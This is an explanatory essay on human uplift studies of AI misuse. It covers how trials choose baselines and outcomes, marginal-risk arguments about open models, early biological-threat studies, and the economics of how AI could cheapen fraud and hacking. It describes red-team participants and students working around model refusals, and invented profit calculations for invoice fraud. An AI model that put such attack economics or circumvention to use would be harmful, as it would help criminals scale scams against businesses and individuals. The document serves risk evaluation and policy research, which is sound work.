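# Uplift baselines and the attacker labor that AI replaces

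## What uplift studies compare

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how much an AI model changes what people can do. Researchers give one group the model and a comparable group only the tools that people had without it, then compare how the two groups perform on the same task. Governments and AI companies use such studies to learn whether a model would help somebody break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and to inform decisions about releasing it. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), however, reports that in November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks made with tools that the agency said gave the typical attacker no new capability.

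An uplift study can easily miss a reduction in the time an attack takes. Suppose both groups can carry out an attack, one in a week and the other in an afternoon. A study that counts only how many people succeeded will find no difference between the groups, even though they differ greatly in hours spent. Which measure matters depends on what attackers do with the hours they save, and people who study AI misuse disagree about that.

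### How a study runs

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies about 16 such studies. Fifteen of the studies were randomized controlled trials, which assign access to the model at random. Random assignment balances skill and motivation between the groups on average, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to the model. The samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Most teams recruited whomever they could reach through partner organizations, social media or direct outreach. In the seven studies that tried to gauge worst-case misuse, the volunteers stood in for attackers.

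*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week laboratory trial held in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. Each worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them a goal for each task and an equipped laboratory, but didn't teach them the techniques or provide a protocol. Participants had to find a method and choose materials themselves.

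All 153 participants took a four-hour course in using language models before the researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. The 76 people in the internet group could use Google, Wikipedia and YouTube and read discussion forums, but not post on them. The researchers blocked their access to language models and messaging apps. The other 77 had the same internet access plus the leading models of the day from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions and could attempt each task as often as time allowed. Assessors who did not know participants' groups judged the work against fixed criteria. The preregistered main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks.

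Trials on hacking follow much the same plan. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial conducted for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The trial gave 157 participants of differing skill a series of cybersecurity challenges that linked together into complete attacks. Half the participants had AI models and the other half did not.

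### The baseline and the outcome

Two design choices largely determine what such a trial can find. The first is the baseline, which is the situation without the AI model, including the tools the comparison group may use. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend giving that group search engines, documentation and whatever else people ordinarily have. Without these, the group would do worse than real attackers do, and the trial would credit the model with help that a search engine already provides. The second choice is whether to include a third arm in which the model attempts the task by itself, which they also recommend. Without that arm, researchers cannot tell whether a person and a model worked together or the person merely passed along what the model produced.

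Keeping AI out of the comparison group has become harder. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) warns that search engines now build AI into their results, and that participants in a comparison group can ask a chatbot about the day's problem at home. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted that they had occasionally used AI tools. Hong and colleagues reran their analysis without those four people and reached the same conclusions. If the model really does help, AI use in the comparison group shrinks the measured difference, so a null result from such a trial is weaker evidence than it looks.

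The baseline can also be a scenario for the whole world instead of a control group. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate what cybercrime would cost if attackers had no AI, or only AI too weak to help them. They use statistics from the preceding two or three years, before attackers used AI widely, and call the risk above that level marginal risk. A company that wants to know how much risk its next release adds would instead use a baseline that includes its competitors' existing models. The same model could therefore have a large marginal risk against the older baseline and almost none against the newer one, even if everyone agreed on the facts.

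Researchers also choose which outcome to record. Most often this is a completion rate, the share of participants who finish within the time limit, however long they took. Hong and colleagues recorded times as well. They found no significant difference in completion of the core tasks, but the group with AI succeeded at one of them about six days sooner.

The time limit determines how far completion rate and time saved diverge. Suppose an attack takes an unaided novice six hours and a model halves that time. With a four-hour limit, only novices using the model finish, so their completion rate is much higher. With a forty-hour limit, both groups finish and their completion rates are the same, although the model still saves three hours. A generous limit suits a study of what a patient attacker could ever achieve, but the completion rate then reflects almost none of the time saved.

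Elapsed time is also an imperfect measure of labor. Participants in the laboratory trial ran several tasks in parallel, so Hong and colleagues treat time to completion as a rough sign of overall efficiency rather than the speed of any one task. An attacker who leaves an AI agent running overnight may wait eight hours for a result but work for ten minutes.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that researchers should describe how a model changes people's behavior instead of testing whether uplift occurred. Such a description would capture the time, effort and wrong turns that a completion rate leaves out. But Paskov and colleagues point out that AI developers have committed to risk thresholds based on evaluations, and it is not obvious how to compare a description with a threshold.

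### Several things called uplift

Organizations use the word "uplift" to mean different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND has applied it to any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Security Institute uses it to mean help that bad actors could get with harmful tasks. Anthropic uses it in a similar sense for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but does not define how to measure it. OpenAI seldom uses the word, and when it does, it means the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison.

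The word "uplift" also presumes that the model helps. Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer because an experiment may find that a model helps, hurts or does nothing. Everyday use of the word is even looser. Martin noted that the NCSC blog post that said the attackers' tools had no new capability also credited them with "an uplift in capability".

Four narrower terms keep these meanings apart.

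Capability uplift means that AI lets an attacker do something the attacker could not do before. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a ratio for it:

U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

A value of 1 means that the model made no difference. If a person can do the task with AI but not without it, the denominator is zero and U is infinite, which they treat as calling for the closest scrutiny. "Performance" may be accuracy, a quality score or the number of items a person processes per minute, so a value of 5 might mean that five times as many people succeed or that the same people work five times as fast. The value alone does not distinguish between these two dangers.

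Labor saving is a reduction in the human hours needed for an attack that was already possible. A fraudster who used to spend a day writing forty tailored emails and now spends twenty minutes has saved labor without gaining a new capability.

Efficacy uplift is the probability that an attack succeeds with AI, divided by the probability without it. Volume uplift is the number of attacks attempted with AI, divided by the number without it. Both definitions come from Murray and colleagues, who get the number of attacks by multiplying the number of attackers by the attempts that each one makes. (They also discuss "target uplift", the ability to go after larger and better-defended victims, but found no simple formula for it.)

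Labor saving reduces the hours an attack takes, while volume uplift increases the number of attacks. Saving labor need not increase volume, since the fraudster might use the saved hours to send two thousand emails a day or might just work less. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses "throughput uplift" for both the greater speed and the greater scale of attacks. Aguirre and colleagues make finer distinctions within a single attacker's work: uplift is "onboarding" when AI gets a beginner started, "execution" when it helps across all the steps, and "efficiency" when people who finish do so faster. Only efficiency uplift is a labor saving, and a completion rate would not measure it.

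### From uplift to expected harm

To see what each kind of uplift contributes to actual damage, it helps to write the damage as a product. Murray and colleagues build their risk models from four factors:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

They apply this to one combination of attacker, target and method at a time and state the result in dollars of economic loss. The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of each step, because an attack fails if any necessary step fails. If an attack has three steps, and each has a 50% chance of success once the previous steps have succeeded, the whole attack has a 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, chance of success. A model that makes one of those steps certain to succeed doubles that chance to 25%.

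Dividing expected harm with AI by expected harm without it gives

change in harm = volume uplift × efficacy uplift × change in damage per success

where each change is a ratio. The invented figures below show how differently the same kind of crime can grow.

| Case | Attackers | Attempts per attacker | Probability of success | Damage per success (dollars) | Expected yearly harm (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
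| No AI | 1,000 | 20 | 1% | 10,000 | 2 million |
| AI doubles the chance of success | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 10,000 | 4 million |
| AI triples the number of attackers | 3,000 | 20 | 1% | 10,000 | 6 million |
| AI quadruples attempts per attacker | 1,000 | 80 | 1% | 10,000 | 8 million |

A completion rate is only a rough guide to the probability of success, because a volunteer attacking a practice target is quite different from a criminal attacking a defended company. When the participants are novices, the rate also helps show whether more people are able to attack. If beginners fail with a search engine and succeed with a model, the pool of possible attackers has grown, though the rate doesn't show how many of them want to attack anyone. The rate also doesn't measure attempts per attacker. In the last row of the table, harm is four times what it was without AI, but a trial that gave people ample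 time would find the same completion rate in both groups.

Real crime would not follow this arithmetic exactly. Extra attempts may go to less promising targets or alert defenders, lowering the probability of success. Attempts may also not rise much. In the nine attack scenarios that Murray and colleagues modeled, the number of attempts per attacker was never the factor that changed expected harm the most. The reasons given included a greater risk of detection by the police and a lack of infrastructure for more attacks. However, most of these estimates came from language models playing the part of security experts, so they are better treated as a hypothesis about attackers, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

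The equation has no term for hours of labor. Saved hours add to expected harm only if they change one of its four terms, for instance because attackers use the time to attack more often or because attacks that take less work draw in new people. Three positions on the choice of baseline follow from different views of how often that happens. Vaccaro and colleagues hold that safety research should measure what a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the primary risk in cyberattacks is a sharp change in the cost of stages that used to be slow, expensive or out of reach for less skilled attackers. The third position is that labor is seldom the bottleneck, the step that limits how many attacks an attacker can complete or profit from, so saving labor changes little.

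## The case for measuring only what AI adds to existing tools

The fullest case for measuring only what AI adds came out of a dispute over open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) anyone can download and run. Critics of open release had pointed out that these models could describe dangerous pathogens or write scam emails. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) replied that such demonstrations lack a comparison. They argued that policy should be based on marginal risk, which is how much an open model adds to the risk society already faces from closed models, search engines and older software. Two months earlier, in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) had called marginal risk the critical question and described the evidence on it as quite limited.

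### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues based their method on threat modeling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how. An analyst follows six steps for each kind of misuse. The example here is spear phishing, in which a scammer tailors an email to a particular victim.

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the attackers, their resources and their method. A low-skilled scammer might plan a campaign and leave the writing to a model.
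2. **Describe the existing risk.** This is the harm that spear phishing does without the model.
3. **Describe the existing defenses.** Email services and operating systems already filter out many malicious messages.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** AI-written emails might get past the filters more often, for example, or arrive in numbers that the defenses cannot handle.
5. **Judge how easily defenders could respond.** They may be able to improve the filters, perhaps with AI of their own.
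6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** A forecast that models will become cheaper to run, for instance, changes how far an attacker could scale up.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against these steps. Only one, on computer-generated child sexual abuse material, covered every step. They wrote that the other six were not necessarily wrong, but did not on their own show that open models had increased the risk. People who cite the paper as proof that the added risk is small overstate its conclusion, which was that nobody had yet measured the added risk properly for most kinds of misuse.

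A study of spear phishing showed that language models could write tailored emails in bulk. Kapoor and colleagues objected that it didn't test whether the emails would get past existing filters, or account for how cheap such emails might already be to write. They similarly criticized a study of voice-cloning scams, which described some companies' safeguards but included little about how well they worked.

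Their comments on disinformation bear more directly on labor. They accepted the finding, from the study they reviewed, that AI made propaganda cheaper to write. But they thought the writing probably cost much less than maintaining fake accounts and keeping a platform's moderators from catching them. If so, a propagandist would still face most of the expense even if the text were free.

In their own assessment of cybersecurity, which covered only finding weaknesses in software, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. Attackers already had automated tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. Defenders could use the same tools, and researchers had already used language models to make one fuzzer test more of a program's code. Kapoor and colleagues also knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating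 this work with open models.

That judgment dates from February 2024. It depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and investing in their use, and on better models not greatly shifting the balance between attack and defense. These assumptions need rechecking for the models of late 2026. The judgment did not cover malware, which Kapoor and colleagues said needed a separate analysis.

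### Why compare with existing tools

The simplest reason to compare AI with existing tools is that any useful tool looks dangerous without the comparison. An open model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so can the public internet. A search engine or a good library would also fail a test that records only whether it gave the information. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

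Existing defenses are another reason to measure only what AI adds. Narayanan and Kapoor found in small tests that language models could write persuasive phishing emails aimed at particular people. They still doubted that the model was the right place to stop them, because the text of a phishing email is ordinary and the harm lies in the linked page or attachment, which the model has no access to. A developer could prevent its model from writing phishing emails only by preventing it from writing emails at all, which would also block marketers. Email scanners and blacklists of malicious web addresses can act on the harmful part, whether a person or a model wrote the text.

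This argument is stronger against efficacy uplift than against volume uplift. Suppose a filter stops 99 of every 100 malicious emails. If a scammer sends 10,000, 100 arrive. If AI lets the scammer send 100,000 and the filter still stops the same share, 1,000 arrive. A larger campaign may be easier to spot, in which case the filter would catch a greater share, but that needs evidence for each kind of attack.

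The comparison also helps governments put restrictions where they will change outcomes. For a would-be bioterrorist, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, information is the easy part. The hard parts are getting materials, doing the laboratory work and spreading the agent. If they are right, withholding information from such a person achieves little, while controls on materials could achieve a lot. Bommasani and colleagues likewise recommended aiming some interventions at choke points downstream of the model. Restricting models also has a price, since open ones support research, competition and outside scrutiny. A restriction that leaves the amount of harm unchanged imposes that price for nothing. (Kapoor and colleagues did not claim to have settled which models developers should release, because their framework has no way to weigh benefits against risks.)

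In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, applied this idea to policy by assessing the marginal risk of open models relative to other technologies, including closed models. NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor open models but not mandate restrictions on them. Because this baseline includes existing models, one could also argue that a new model adds little risk if equivalent ones are already available. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against comparing new models only with existing ones, because the total risk could then grow with every release.

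### The biological studies of early 2024

The claim that AI gives "no uplift beyond internet search" owes much to two studies of biological threats, both published in January 2024.

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) of RAND had teams of researchers play attackers planning a biological attack. The main comparison divided 12 three-person teams among four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two had the internet and one of two language models available in the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member.

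Eight experts in biology or security then rated the plans from 1 to 9. Mouton and colleagues combined the ratings for biological and operational feasibility into a "viability score" by multiplying them and taking the square root, so a plan rated very low on either could not score well overall. The average was 3.52 for the internet-only teams and 3.30 for the teams with a model. If the models had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough for an effective attack.

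With so few teams, the study could detect only differences of about one point or more. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they would need ten times as many teams to detect the small difference they saw. Team membership also seemed to matter more than access to a model. A team outside the main comparison, made up of people skilled at getting around AI safeguards, received the highest score, though its plan skipped a review that had lowered the other scores. Mouton and colleagues attributed the team's success mainly to careful reading of the scientific literature.

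The researchers wanted to know whether a model would make planning more effective or more efficient, but the viability score measured only the quality of the plan. Saved time could affect the score only if a team used it to improve its plan. One team said that its model "just saves time" and that it offered nothing that wasn't in the literature. Another thought its model might have slowed the team down.

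OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study with shorter tasks. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The experts with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone answered five research questions that together covered the stages of creating a biological threat, and graders scored the answers without knowing who had used the model.

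GPT-4 raised average accuracy scores by 0.88 points out of ten for experts and 0.25 for students. It raised completeness scores by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, although it noted that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only test. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

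OpenAI also recorded how long people took and found no evidence that the model saved time. This is evidence against the idea that early studies found no labor savings only because nobody looked for them. But some students spent part of their time trying to get around the model's refusals, and each task took only 20 to 30 minutes, so the result is weak evidence about work that takes weeks.

The participants found dangerous information online more easily than OpenAI had expected. Because bioterrorism is still rare, OpenAI inferred that the bottleneck was more likely to be laboratory access or relevant scientific expertise. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the obstacles. They welcomed the study's internet baseline but pointed out that the study left open whether AI could help someone obtain a laboratory, reagents and equipment.

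A month later, Kapoor and colleagues cited both studies as finding that language models do not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. But neither study was large enough to rule out a moderate effect, and Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned readers not to treat the findings as conclusive. The models tested are also now more than three years old. Vaccaro and colleagues calculate uplift ratios of 0.94 for the RAND study and 1.15 for OpenAI's, but list ratios of roughly 2 to 2.5 for the strongest models in trials that Anthropic published in 2025. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that OpenAI later classified its ChatGPT Agent as having high capability in biology. The two studies remain good examples of how to use a baseline, but they are no longer evidence about what current models add.

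### One catastrophe or thousands of crimes

In January 2026 Vaccaro and colleagues proposed using this kind of comparison as a core measure of AI safety. They define harmful capability uplift as the advantage a determined user gains from a model beyond what open-source documents, search engines and commodity software provide. They also want researchers to change their statistical methods, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They say a trial should be large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. Finding no significant difference doesn't show that the effect is negligible, so researchers should then test whether it is small enough to dismiss.

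For a catastrophe, it makes sense to measure whether people can complete the task at all, because that matters far more than how long it takes them. Suppose 20 people a year seriously try to start a pandemic and none of them has the ability. If a model only halves the time they spend on failed attempts, the risk doesn't change. But if it gives each of them an independent 5% chance of success, the yearly probability of at least one pandemic becomes 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

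Governments and companies also can't learn the risk by counting past disasters. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* rejects waiting to see whether a biological attack happens before deciding on safeguards. Trials have to supply the evidence in advance. Time still matters, because some people who would never attempt a three-year project might attempt a one-month project, but the shorter project is dangerous only if someone can finish it.

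Fraud and routine hacking are different because many people can already do them. A scammer whose email fails can send another, so the damage depends heavily on how often scammers try. Completion rates also measure uplift poorly for these tasks. If H is the share of people who finish without AI, the uplift ratio U cannot exceed 1/H, because at most everyone finishes with AI. If 80% of the comparison group can write a convincing scam email, U can be no higher than 1.25, even if the model reduces the work from a day to a minute.

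Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect a trial might be designed to detect. If the trial measures completion rates, a fivefold uplift is possible only when no more than 20% of people succeed without AI. Quality scores also have a maximum. If every team with a model in the RAND study had written a perfect plan, the ratio would have been only 9 ÷ 3.52, or about 2.6. A threshold that is reasonable for a task almost nobody can do may therefore be impossible to reach for a known attack, one that relies on published weaknesses, existing tools or established scripts.

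### Marginal risk and marginal capability

Someone can accept that policy should respond to the risk a model adds without accepting that researchers can find that risk by checking whether people do a task better with the model than with a search engine. People often conflate the two claims, but a model can add risk without making anyone better at the task.

Under Kapoor and colleagues' framework, making abuse cheaper and easier counts as marginal risk, provided there is evidence that it increases harm. People had long used Photoshop to make sexual images of others without their consent, but Kapoor and colleagues still judged the marginal risk of open models to be considerable, in part because a model adapted for the purpose makes such images much easier for non-experts to produce. They also warned that the volume of AI-generated child sexual abuse material could overwhelm the police.

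*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a more explicit method, which a developer could use to argue that its safeguards are adequate. The developer first estimates the existing risk without the AI assistant, based on how long it takes to cause harm and how willing novices are to spend that time. It then makes the same estimate with the assistant available, adding the time users would need to get around the safeguards. The difference between the two estimates is the risk the assistant adds.

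Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 people would spend 400 hours on a crime and 200 people would spend 40. A model that cuts the work from 400 hours to 40 raises the number of willing offenders from 10 to 200. This adds risk even if all 200 could have committed the crime without the model. If safeguards add 100 hours, the total becomes 140 hours, and most of the 200 lose interest. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also accounts for attack volume, since its estimates include how many attacks each attacker makes in a year.

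Most trials measure only how well people do a task. Vaccaro and colleagues' ratio allows for speed, but they list time as an outcome for only one of the nine studies they review, OpenAI's. The others used accuracy, plan quality, completion or similar scores. A null result on such a score is evidence that the model did not make people better at the task. Concluding that the model adds no risk also requires assuming that saving attackers labor would not lead to more harm. Kapoor and colleagues offered a reason to believe something similar about disinformation, which they expected to cost more to distribute than to write. Whether the assumption holds for fraud or hacking depends on what those attackers spend their time and money on.

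## The case that cheaper attacks are the larger risk

An attack can become far more common without anyone getting better at it. In an example with invented figures, a fraudster tricks small businesses into paying false invoices. Without AI, each attempt takes 20 hours of research and correspondence, and the fraudster's time is worth $50 an hour. One attempt in 20 succeeds, and a success yields $15,000. With an AI model, an attempt takes one hour and $20 of computing, but the messages are a little less convincing, so one attempt in 25 succeeds.

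| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt (dollars) | 1,000 | 70 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 4% |
| Average return from an attempt (dollars) | 750 | 600 |
| Average profit from an attempt (dollars) | −250 | 530 |
| Cost per successful attack (dollars) | 20,000 | 1,750 |
| Attempts in a 2,000-hour working year | 100 | 2,000 |
| Successes in that year | 5 | 80 |

Researchers who tested this task with a generous time limit would compare a 5% success rate per attempt without the model to 4% with it. The efficacy uplift is 0.8, so they would correctly report no uplift, or even that the model made people slightly worse at fraud. But a full-time fraudster with the model makes 20 times as many attempts, and so has 20 × 0.8 = 16 times as many successes.

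The example also shows why more people might take up the fraud. Without AI, someone whose time is worth $50 an hour loses $250 on an average attempt, and the fraud pays only for people whose time is worth less than $37.50 an hour. Those people are already committing it, and AI lets each of them do more. With the model, it also pays for people whose time is worth between $37.50 and $580 an hour. Poorer victims become worth attacking too. At $50 an hour and the same success rates, a successful attack costs $20,000 without AI and $1,750 with it, so a business that could lose only $3,000 becomes a profitable target.

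The sixteenfold increase depends on some generous assumptions, including that the fraudster never runs out of equally promising targets and that nothing limits how fast they can collect the money. Suppose each success also requires 100 hours of moving money between accounts, and AI doesn't shorten that work. An attempt then takes 25 hours on average without AI and 5 hours with it. A year's work yields 4 successes without AI and 16 with it, which is a fourfold increase.

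The example also assumes that defenses stay the same. If businesses responded by checking invoices more carefully, the success rate with AI would have to fall from 4% to 0.25% to bring the fraudster back to five successes a year. At $50 an hour, the fraud would stop being profitable before that, at about 0.47%. In the example, one person steals $1.2 million a year, which suggests that at least one of these assumptions would fail in practice.

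### The cost collapse argument

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind based a method for testing AI models on this kind of reasoning. They list capability uplift, throughput uplift (greater speed and scale), and new threats from autonomous systems. Their main worry, which they call cost collapse, is that AI will make the slow and expensive stages of an attack cheap. For instance, finding a previously unknown weakness in software can take an expert months. That expense has limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups.

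On this view, capability and cost are hard to separate. An attack that takes a team of experts six months is out of reach for a lone criminal largely because of its cost. If AI reduces the work to a weekend, the result could be called either a new capability or a very large labor saving. Measuring costs would capture both that change and the benefit to the experts, who could already carry out the attack.

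Rodriguez and colleagues argue that defenders can't do much with the results of existing tests. A company can't use a model's high score on a reverse-engineering puzzle to decide whether to buy different software or change how it responds to incidents. They propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical cyberattacks as AI improves, just as statisticians measure inflation by repeatedly pricing the same basket of goods.

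The first of the method's four stages is choosing the basket. For this, Rodriguez and colleagues drew on Google's data on past incidents and more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries. The attempts include reading up on published weaknesses, getting help with scripts and making fraudulent business emails more persuasive. Because the records count attempts to use AI rather than successful attacks, they show what attackers wanted help with but not how much help they got.

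From this material they chose seven types of attack:

- phishing
- malware, such as ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a website or network
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which slips commands to a website's database
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages
- zero-day attacks, which use weaknesses that defenders don't yet know about

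They favored attacks that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI. The last criterion makes sense for deciding which attacks to watch, but it weakens the comparison with inflation, because a statistician who filled the basket with goods likely to get cheaper would overstate the general fall in prices.

In the second stage, Rodriguez and colleagues look for bottlenecks, which they define as phases that account for at least 10% of an attack's estimated cost. An expensive phase is not necessarily the one that limits how many attacks take place. The researchers asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the working days and direct expenses needed to repeat each phase of 13 major attacks without AI, assuming that a Google security specialist of median skill did the work. They then converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year.

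| Phase of the attack | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the malicious tools | 9 | 36% |
| Studying the target | 7 | 19% |
| Stealing data or doing damage once inside | 5 | 18% |
| Using a weakness to break in | 4 | 10% |
| Delivering the attack to the target | 4 | 8% |
| Keeping remote control of the machines | 3 | 6% |
| Installing a lasting foothold | 2 | 3% |

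These estimates imply a limit to how much AI could reduce costs by taking over a single phase. If a model prepared the malicious tools for free and did nothing else, about 64% of the average cost would remain, and if it also studied the target for free, 45% would remain. The invented fraud became 93% cheaper, which would require AI to do most of the work in almost every phase. However, the 13 cases were among the most damaging attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear program, and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. Few fraudsters earn $500,000 a year, and the costs of routine fraud may be distributed very differently among the phases.

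In the third stage, researchers design tests for the expensive phases. Besides success rates, they measure how long the model takes compared with a person or an ordinary tool, how much skill its user needs, and how easily it can repeat the task against many targets. The fourth stage combines these measurements into a "cost differential score". A higher score means the model could change the economics of attacks more. Such a score would reflect the saving in the fraud example.

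Rodriguez and colleagues did not publish a numerical score, though. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, 50 hacking challenges and let it run up to 30 commands on each. It solved 11: both of the trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It succeeded most often at avoiding detection and attribution (40%) and least often at exploiting weaknesses (about 6%). The researchers used the results to chart where AI might reduce costs. But without a record of how long people take on the same challenges, nobody can work out how much labor the model would save.

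The researchers concluded that AI mainly increased attackers' speed and scale and did not yet enable breakthroughs. The model failed 39 of the 50 challenges, which supports the claim about breakthroughs. The claim about speed and scale depends more on the misuse records and the researchers' judgment. Google's newer models have long superseded Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the result doesn't show what attackers can do with AI now. The cost argument doesn't depend on this result, because if newer models do enable breakthroughs, attackers gain new capabilities as well as lower costs.

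### Attacks that scale and attacks that don't

The idea that labor costs protect most people is older than language models. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley asked why so few internet users come to harm when so many neglect basic security. His answer was that there are two kinds of attack, with different economics.

The cost of a scalable attack hardly depends on how many people it reaches. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a report on Herley's presentation of the paper, gives the example of phishing: once the infrastructure is in place, 10 million emails cost barely more to send than 5 million. A targeted attack requires work on each victim, so twice as many victims cost about twice as much. In Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014) the difference appears as a pair of formulas, where C(N) is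 the cost of attacking N people:

scalable: C(2N) ≪ 2 × C(N)

targeted: C(N) ∝ N

Because targeted attackers reach so few people, they have to pick victims who are worth much more than average. Everyone else faces only mass-produced attacks, which are easier to recognize and filter. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of a bank customer whose password is the name of a dog. An attacker who learned the name could open the account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield.

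Many scams combine the two kinds. The email from a supposed Nigerian prince costs almost nothing to send, but everyone who replies needs hours of personal attention. Herley (2012) argued in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that this is why the emails are so absurd. A more believable story would attract more replies, mostly from people who would become suspicious before they paid. The absurd story puts those people off before the scammer has spent any time on them.

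Herley put the condition for profit in a short formula. If C is the cost of an attack and G is the net gain from a victim who pays, attacking a group makes money only when

share of the group who would pay > C ÷ (G + C)

The denominator, G + C, is the full payoff from a success, so the threshold is the cost of an attempt divided by that payoff. In the invoice fraud, the threshold without AI is 1,000 ÷ 15,000, or 6.7%, which is above the 5% success rate. With AI, the threshold falls to 70 ÷ 15,000, or about 0.5%, well below the 4% success rate.

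The same formula shows what happens when the attacker does not have an endless supply of equally good targets. In one of Herley's examples, 1% of people would pay if attacked, and the attacker has an imperfect way of ranking people by how promising they look. Suppose an attack costs $100 and a success brings in $1,000. It is worth going down the list until a person's chance of paying drops to 10%. By Herley's figures, that means attacking 1.6% of the population and catching about a third of those who would pay. Now let AI reduce the cost to $10. The cutoff drops to 1%, and the best strategy is to attack about 19% of the population, which catches 82% of those who would pay. The number of people attacked rises more than elevenfold, but the number of victims only 2.4-fold, because the attacker had already picked the best prospects. (Herley did not model AI; this applies the 2012 formula and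 ranking curve to a lower cost.)

That is a much smaller increase in victims than in the invoice example, where every new target was as good as the last. Counting attempts could therefore exaggerate the growth in harm, though the extra attempts would still burden everyone who has to deal with them.

AI makes each targeted attack cheaper, though not quite scalable in Herley's sense, because each victim still uses some computing. *LLMs and Phishing* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2023) applied Herley's account to chatbots soon after ChatGPT appeared. It argued that scams were limited by the slow work of persuading people who had replied, and that a chatbot could do this work with thousands of people at once. A scammer who can handle more replies can send a more plausible opening email. This was a prediction at the time, but WIRED's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) has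 since described an experiment in which chatbots handled the trust-building conversations of a simulated romance scam, by some measures better than people did.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, make a similar argument about hacking. Attackers used to choose between depth, meaning a lot of effort on one valuable target, and breadth, meaning the same crude attack on millions of people. With AI, they might have both. The argument starts from a simple model of what an attack is worth:

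value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding and developing the attack

The last term is mostly a fixed cost, which is why obscure software has been fairly safe. A program with 10,000 users may be easier to attack than one with 10 million, but it is not a thousand times easier, so criminals have concentrated on the popular program. If AI makes it cheap to find simple weaknesses, programs with few users become worth attacking. AI could also raise the profit per victim. Ransomware criminals make much the same demand of every victim because studying each victim's files would take too long, but a model could read them.

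Carlini and colleagues don't think the model's errors would spoil this business. If 10% of attempts fail because the model hallucinated a weakness, the attacker loses about 10% of the income. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, likewise argue that attackers need only a small success rate when each attempt is cheap. A hospital or a bank could not tolerate software that fails so often. Reliability is therefore a poor measure of a model's usefulness to criminals, at least where a failed attempt does them little harm, but it matters more if failures alert the victim or help the police.

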